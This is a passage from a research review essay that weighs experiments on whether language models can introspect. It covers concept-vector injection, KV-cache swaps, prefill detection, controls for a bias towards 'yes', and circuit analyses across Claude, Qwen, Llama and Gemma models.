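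The paper doesn't exclude this explanation. In Lindsey's "bread" experiment, Claude Opus 4.1 could still repeat the original sentence after a moderate injection, which served as a check for this kind of problem. G. and Lindsey report no such check, and their model would probably fail it. Their swap replaces the entries for the question instead of adding something to them, so a model asked to quote the question would most likely answer "Describe haggis". The researchers' transcript still shows the original question, but the model can no longer read it. An outside reader who saw a request to describe haggis followed by a paragraph about pizza would also be suspicious.

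Li's experiments with the customer-support agent point the same way, because overwriting the entries for the customer's role changed Qwen3-8B's decision once the model wrote out its reasoning before deciding. The Llama model in the haggis experiment also writes an analysis before its verdict, so it can reread the question.

A mismatch with the question can't fully explain the model's detections, since it also detected "Haggis is" before any swap, when the question only asked for a food and haggis was a good answer. The model may have compared haggis with the food it would have chosen. It may also have noticed that "Haggis is" is an odd way to begin. In a transcript that G. and Lindsey print, the same model answers a similar request with "The concept I've chosen is". The system prompt instructed it to check whether the first sentence used phrasing it would naturally choose, which anyone familiar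 with its style could do from the text. Swapping in "Describe haggis" makes the same opening sound natural, so if this explanation is right, the verdict should also change.

### Changing the plan but not the question

To separate the two interpretations, researchers could swap in a question that the existing answer still fits but that the model would usually answer differently. For example, suppose the model usually answers "pizza" to "Think of a food" and "sushi" to "Think of a dish", though pizza is a good answer to both. The table shows what each interpretation predicts when the answer keeps its usual style.

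| Question in the cache after the swap | Topic of the answer | Verdict if the model checks its plan | Verdict if it checks the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe haggis | Pizza | Prefilled | Prefilled |
| Describe haggis | Haggis | Not prefilled | Not prefilled |
| Think of a dish | Pizza | Prefilled | Not prefilled |

The first two rows correspond to the experiments that G. and Lindsey ran, and both readings predict the same verdicts there. Their predictions differ only in the third row.

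Researchers could even swap stored states between identical prompts. An earlier message about Scotland might make the model favour haggis when it then reads "Think of a food". Researchers could copy the stored states for those words into a conversation without that message, where the states would lean towards haggis. The researchers would still need to check that the model could repeat the prompt and didn't think it was about Scottish food.

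Maar and colleagues' method allows a more precise edit. Their data include neutral questions that either of two nouns could answer, such as "eye" and "heart". After the model had answered "heart", researchers could add the difference that favours "eye" at the question mark, leave the question's other tokens unchanged, then ask for the verdict. Because this difference comes from questions that hint at eyes or hearts, it may also change what the question seems to be about. Before asking for the verdict, researchers should therefore have the model repeat the question and say whether "heart" is an acceptable answer.

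An easier test needs no access to the cache. If the verdict depends on a stored leaning, the model should more often misreport a freely written answer as not its own when sampling happens to produce a food it rarely picks. A high rate of false reports for haggis would be weak evidence, because people also find haggis an unusual choice. The evidence would be stronger if, among foods equally popular with people, the rate were higher for those the model picks less often.

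Even a clear success in one of the swap tests would not rule out recomputation, because the model could use the altered states to work out again which food it would name. Recomputation would be less likely if the verdict still changed when researchers swapped only the late-layer entries, since the early layers would still hold the original wording.

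## Detecting a change to earlier activations that left no trace in the text

In the tests described so far, the model judged text, such as the word "bread" or a paragraph about pizza. In another kind of test, researchers change a model's activations, leave the transcript unchanged, and ask the model whether anything has happened. A model that only re-reads the transcript can only guess.

### Injected thoughts

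Lindsey gave Claude models a prompt explaining that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into their activations and would do so on half the trials. The model had to say whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about. On injection trials, Lindsey added a concept's vector to the activations at one layer, starting just before the question and continuing while the model answered.

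Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the model. Without an injection, the standard Claude models reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials. If the true false-alarm rate were 3%, 100 trials would pass without a false alarm only about 5% of the time, so the true rate is probably below 3%.

A reply counted as a success only if it made sense, named the right concept, and claimed a detection before mentioning the concept. The order matters because a model can learn about an injection from its own words. When Lindsey injected "amphitheaters" at a late layer, the model first denied detecting anything. It continued, "My current mental state feels like my typical amphitheaters", stopped at the odd word, and only then reported an injected thought about amphitheaters. Someone reading the text could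 have drawn the same conclusion. In a reply under an "ocean" injection, the model denied detecting a thought and added that the ocean remained calm, apparently without noticing what it had written.

Even with this rule, the vector might just make the model inclined to talk about the concept, and claiming a detection might be the easiest way to bring it up. Lindsey therefore tried a prompt that told the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 could now bring up amphitheaters without claiming a detection, but it still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials.

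Opus 4.1 also reported 9 of 100 injections of random vectors, which had to be larger than concept vectors to have any effect. The words it named in those cases had no discernible pattern. It could apparently detect a disturbance and then make up its content.

None of this shows that the model accessed an earlier state. The software was still adding the vector while the model answered, so the model could have been responding to a disturbance in its current activations rather than to anything in the cache.

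### An injection that ends before the question

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues removed this possibility in experiments that mainly used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The first user message described the experiment, and a fixed placeholder served as the model's reply. While the model processed this first turn, the researchers added a concept's vector at layers 21 to 42 of 64. They then switched the vector off, kept the cache, and added a second message that asked whether the model detected an injected thought in its previous message. They started the model's answer with "The answer is" and measured the probability that the next token would be "yes".

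The model wrote nothing while the vector was active, so it had no strange output to learn from. The injection had also ended before the question arrived. Its only remaining trace was in the keys and values of the first turn.

When the researchers just asked the question, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. They then added a document to the first message. It explained, following Janus, how information travels through the KV cache, and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With this document, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.8% to 39.9%.

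The model processed the document while the vector was active, so the document also gave it more tokens with altered activations to consult later. The researchers tested this effect with filler text of the same length. Balanced accuracy was 70% with the explanation and at most 57% with the filler or any other document, so the extra tokens can't account for most of the gain.

Whether the prompt was true mattered much less. When the researchers falsely told the model that they had fine-tuned its weights and gave it the explanatory document, accuracy was 84%, higher than with the true description. Accuracy was also 84% when they used the meaningless filler as the document and asked vaguely whether some concept seemed "particularly salient". Pearson-Vogel and colleagues conclude that the model can't tell exactly what they did to it. They also concede that the vague question is easier, because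 a model could answer it from the lingering concept without detecting the interference.

### Picking the concept from a list

In a second task, the model had to choose the injected concept from a numbered list of nine, which the researchers reshuffled between trials. The vector was off by then and the answer was a digit, so a leftover tendency to say "death" would not help the model find the right number.

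The researchers measured success by mutual information, which is how much the model's answer $Y$ reveals about the injected concept $X$:

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} P(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}$$

The mutual information between the injected concept and the model's answer is zero if the answers have nothing to do with the injection. If the model is always right about nine equally likely concepts, it is $\log_2 9$, or 3.17 bits. The best of the 24 combinations of wording and document reached 1.66 bits. Someone who saw only the model's answer would be, on average, about as uncertain as if there were three equally likely concepts instead of nine.

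That average combines very different results for different words. In the best condition, the model gave "programming" 99.9% of the probability when it was the right answer, "death" 89% and "truth" 86%, but it never identified "cats" or "bread". Mutual information can also be high when the model makes consistent mistakes. If a model answered "truth" whenever the researchers injected "bread", and at no other time, they could infer the injected word perfectly from its wrong answer.

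The 1.66 bits came from a prompt with poetic wording and a document about the history of human introspection. With that prompt, the model's yes-or-no answers about whether there had been an injection were no better than chance. So the cache can hold a good deal of information about which concept the researchers injected even when the model's answers don't show whether they injected one.

### A signal that fades in the last layers

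The figures for the list task come from layer 62, not from the model's output. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts the residual stream at an intermediate layer into token probabilities as if that layer were the last. This gives a rough idea of what the model would answer if it stopped there.

On the yes-or-no question, injected and normal runs differed little until about layer 48, although the injection ended at layer 42. They then separated, and the probability of "yes" in injected runs came close to 100% around layers 58 to 62 before dropping sharply in the last two or three layers. The information about which concept was injected followed a similar pattern.

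A model can therefore answer "no" while its late layers still distinguish the two kinds of run. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned in training to deny such abilities, may have learned from ordinary text that AI assistants don't introspect, or may answer unfamiliar questions cautiously. They tested none of these explanations. The logit lens may also exaggerate the contrast, since the model never had to answer from layer 60.

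The researchers repeated the experiment on two larger models. The table gives balanced accuracy with the true description of the injection (guessing would score 50%).

| Model | No document | Explanatory document |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 50.1% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55% | 88.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.2% | 37.9% |

The document had the opposite effect on Llama. With the document, Llama's probability of answering "yes" was 97% when there had been no injection. Its accuracy of 37.9% implies a probability of about 73% when there had been one, so Llama was less likely to report an injection when one had happened. The document seems to have made Llama answer as if it could introspect, without helping it do so. The Qwen result therefore seems less likely to reflect a general ability that the right explanation brings out.

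To test a more realistic change to the cache, the researchers had a fine-tuned, broadly misaligned variant of the Qwen model build it for the first turn. The original model's probability of answering "yes" to the question about injection then rose by only 0.8 percentage points, compared with 11.9 points on questions without a clear answer, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza. The researchers do not count this as detection.

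### Does injection just produce "yes"?

Most of these tests use a yes-or-no question to which the model normally answers "no", so anything that makes "yes" more likely in general would look like detection.

In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) injected a vector into Llama-3.1-8B at the tokens of one sentence and asked whether the model had detected a thought there. After adjusting for the model's usual preference for "no", accuracy reached 97.3%. But the same injections moved the model towards "yes" by almost the same amount when it was asked whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999, which suggests a general bias towards "yes" rather than detection. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports the same problem in other small models.

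Lindsey had run a similar check and found no increase in "yes" answers to unrelated questions. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found shifts of less than 0.2 percentage points on questions with an obvious answer. But a bias toward "yes" can be too small to notice when measured in probabilities. The rise from 0.8% to 39.9% is a shift of about 4.4 in log-odds. If a model gives "yes" a probability of one in a million on the underwater question, the same shift would raise it to less than one in ten thousand.

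Questions that are difficult for the model are a better control, and the injection did affect its answers to these. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked questions such as whether snakes have eyelids (they don't), the probability of "yes" rose by up to 25.8 points. With several prompts, it rose more on these questions than on the question about injection. With the explanatory document, it rose most on the question about injection, by 39.1 points.

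A related critique, based on tests of 14 open-weight models, is that injection pulls confident answers towards uncertainty. A firm "no" moves towards "yes", and a firm "yes" moves towards "no". In those tests, however, the vector stayed active while the model answered. One of Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' results also fits this account poorly. With a poetic document, the model said "yes" 47% of the time without an injection, and the injection lowered that figure. A pull towards uncertainty should have left an answer so close to even odds roughly where it was. (The drop isn't good evidence of detection either, since the injection made the model less likely to report one.)

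Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also replaced the concept vectors with random ones of the same size. Averaged over 16 prompts, these raised the probability of "yes" by 0.24 percentage points, compared with 21.1 for concept vectors. So not every disturbance of that size produces the effect, but meaningful vectors could still cause a bias towards "yes", because random directions may have less influence on what a model computes. The list task is stronger evidence, since a bias towards "yes" can't explain how the model picks out a digit.

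Hahami and colleagues similarly found that Llama-3.1-8B could use an injected vector to answer other questions even though its yes-or-no answers were uninformative. They showed the model ten sentences, injected a vector at one of them, and asked which one it was. The model was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. It could also tell which of two sentences had received the stronger injection, with up to 83% accuracy.

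Both abilities depended on injecting in the first few layers and disappeared by about layer 10. A change that early is close to a change in the words themselves, so the model may have just been pointing to the sentence that seemed odd. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) provides some evidence against this explanation. In a similar task, the researchers put the concept's name into the text instead of injecting its vector, and models were poor at locating it.

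### Detecting that something happened, but not what

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Dissociating Direct Access from Inference in AI Introspection*, repeated Lindsey's test with 821 concepts on two very large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama-3.1-405B. Both reported injections at substantial rates and never reported one without an injection. (These rates leave out garbled and off-topic replies, which were common at high strengths.)

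The models were much worse at naming the concept. Qwen named a wrong concept 4,733 times, and three quarters of these wrong answers were "apple". Wrong names appeared about 12 words into the reply, and correct ones 15 to 43 words in, depending on the layer. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before the reply began, Qwen detected it about as often as before, but with injections in the middle and later layers it mentioned the right concept much less often. Their explanation is that the model first detects that something is unusual and then guesses the concept, and that if the vector is still active, it eventually makes the model produce the right word.

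Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues found the same gap between reporting an injection and naming the concept when they tested Qwen3-VL-8B, a smaller model that also takes images. The model reported 61% of concept injections and 9% of random ones, but named the concept in only 3.3% of trials.

This seems to conflict with the list task, in which the model could often pick the injected concept even though the vector was off. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the list task shows only that the effects of an injection persist in the cache, not that the model recognises them. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit. A list may also make the task easier by letting the model match each name against what is in the cache instead of finding the name unaided.

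An independent attempt to repeat Lindsey's test on Llama-3.1-405B had no successes in 400 trials. It used only two concepts, injected them in the second half of the model, and counted a reply as a success only if it also named the concept. Lederman and Mahowald found that this model named concepts best when they injected at layer 30 of 126, so the failure may be due more to the choice of layer than to the model. The result still suggests that Lindsey's method of injecting two thirds of the way through the model doesn't transfer easily.

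Lederman and Mahowald have changed their minds about how the models detect injections. An injected vector makes a model expect text about, say, volcanoes, so the model might find its prompt surprising and infer that something is wrong with itself, much as people can infer that they are drunk because the room seems to spin. To test this, they asked injected models to read a conversation with a fictional model, which had said only "Ok.", and judge whether that model had received a thought. A model that was only reacting to an odd prompt should report injections as often for the fictional model as for itself. But Qwen reported its own far more often, by up to 51 percentage points when the injection was at layer 25. In the first version of the paper, they took this difference as evidence of direct access to internal states.

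The prompt about the other model was also much longer. When they asked the model about itself in an equally long prompt, it also gave few reports at early layers. With a short prompt about another model, reports were much more frequent, though often still less frequent than with the first-person version. In a later version of the paper, they explain that they lost confidence in direct access because of these results.

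They also found that the set-up makes models somewhat prone to accepting false claims. They kept the wording about trials and controls but asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. Qwen always said no without an injection, but with one it said yes in up to 16% of cases. For the real question the figure was 30% to 60%, so the prompt may account for a fair part of the effect, but not all of it.

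### Prompts that models mistake for injections

If a model is only reporting that something is unusual, it should also do so when the cause is visible in the text. Singh and colleagues tested this by leaving the activations unchanged and adding misleading instructions, such as "You are obsessed with X", just before the usual description of the experiment.

Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B both reproduced Lindsey's pattern, with few false alarms and a fair number of detections, but they also frequently reported an injected thought after the misleading instructions. In a second version, the researchers added a third possible answer, that the prompt had manipulated the model. Llama performed near chance and mostly answered that its activations had been changed, while Qwen tended to answer that nothing had happened. Gemma-3-27B reproduced Lindsey's result fairly well but also failed with three options.

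The model's mistake is understandable in the version with two options, because it had just been told to be obsessed with a topic and could answer only that it had an injected thought or that everything was normal. The failure is harder to excuse in the version with three options, because the model could have re-read the instruction in the transcript.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues point out that a misleading instruction also changes a model's hidden states, so a model might register the change correctly but be wrong about its source. Singh and colleagues agree that knowing about a state and knowing its source are separate abilities. They claim only that detection in Lindsey's test doesn't show that models track interventions on their activations in particular. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues haven't compared misleading instructions with such interventions in their own set-up, so it remains open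 whether the signal in Qwen's cache would distinguish them.

### How a model might detect an injection

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces the detection step in Gemma-3-27B, in an experiment modelled on Lindsey's. By default, a group of features in layers 45 to 61, which the researchers call gates, makes the model answer "no". An injection at layer 37 activates many other features, called evidence carriers, in the layers just above it. These suppress the gates, so the model no longer answers "no".

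To test this account, the researchers injected a concept and reset the gates to the values they would have had without the injection. Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. In the reverse test, they set the gates to their values from an injected run but injected nothing, and the model reported an injection up to 25.1% of the time. There are hundreds of thousands of evidence carriers, and no small group of them was essential.

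The circuit helps with two of the disputes above. For 23.3% of pairs of easily detected concepts, the difference between the two vectors triggered detection in both directions. This should not happen if detection came from vectors that happen to point towards "yes", because reversing a vector should then reverse its effect. The study also supports the view that detection and naming are separate, because naming depended on largely different mechanisms in later layers. When the researchers reset the gates and made the model name a concept anyway, it was right 46.2% of the time, down from 57.7%.

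The ability to detect injections seems to come from DPO, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. An OLMo model reported injections indiscriminately until that stage, after which it could distinguish injected runs from normal ones. The base version of Gemma reported an injection in about 40% of trials, whether or not there was one.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues saw their signal fade in the last layers. Gates that suppress a "yes" until enough evidence arrives would explain this, and perhaps also why the right prompt could restore the signal. They consider this explanation plausible but haven't checked whether the same features are involved. No one has shown that Gemma's circuit responds to a change that exists only in the cache.

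### Depending on a state and representing it

Even if a model's report depends on its earlier activations, Singh and colleagues would not call it introspection in the strong sense. They require second-order computation, in which the report comes from a representation about another of the model's states. A model also uses its hidden states when it judges whether a film review is positive, and nobody thinks it is introspecting.

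Accurate detection alone doesn't show that a model can access its prior internal states, because a threshold alarm that reacts only to the size of the activations could also be right every time. Such an alarm works like the metal strip in a thermostat, which bends as the room warms up.

Lindsey argued that a yes-or-no question makes such shortcuts less likely, because to say "yes, I detect a thought", the model must somehow have registered that the thought was there. The alarm is a counterexample, because it produces that answer directly from the size of the activations.

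The simplest version of the alarm doesn't explain the Qwen results, because Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also injected random vectors as large as the concept vectors, and these produced almost no reports. Gemma's circuit is also more elaborate than a simple alarm, since it combines weak evidence from a huge number of features, but it is still a kind of alarm. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues claim only that the injected representation persists and that later processing uses it to answer the question, and they say that none of their results requires anything more.

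Singh and colleagues describe what would count as better evidence. The internal signal should respond to different kinds of abnormal processing. It should also track the intervention rather than its usual side effects, which researchers can test by, for example, making activations large without intervening. The model should also use the signal for other purposes, such as deciding how much to hedge.

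A model's caution could be used to test whether it has access to its earlier states. Researchers could inject a vector while the model reads one of two documents, stop the injection, and then ask ordinary questions about both without mentioning injections. If the model became more cautious only about the document it read during the injection, without becoming less accurate, it would be using information about its earlier processing for something other than answering a question about injected thoughts.
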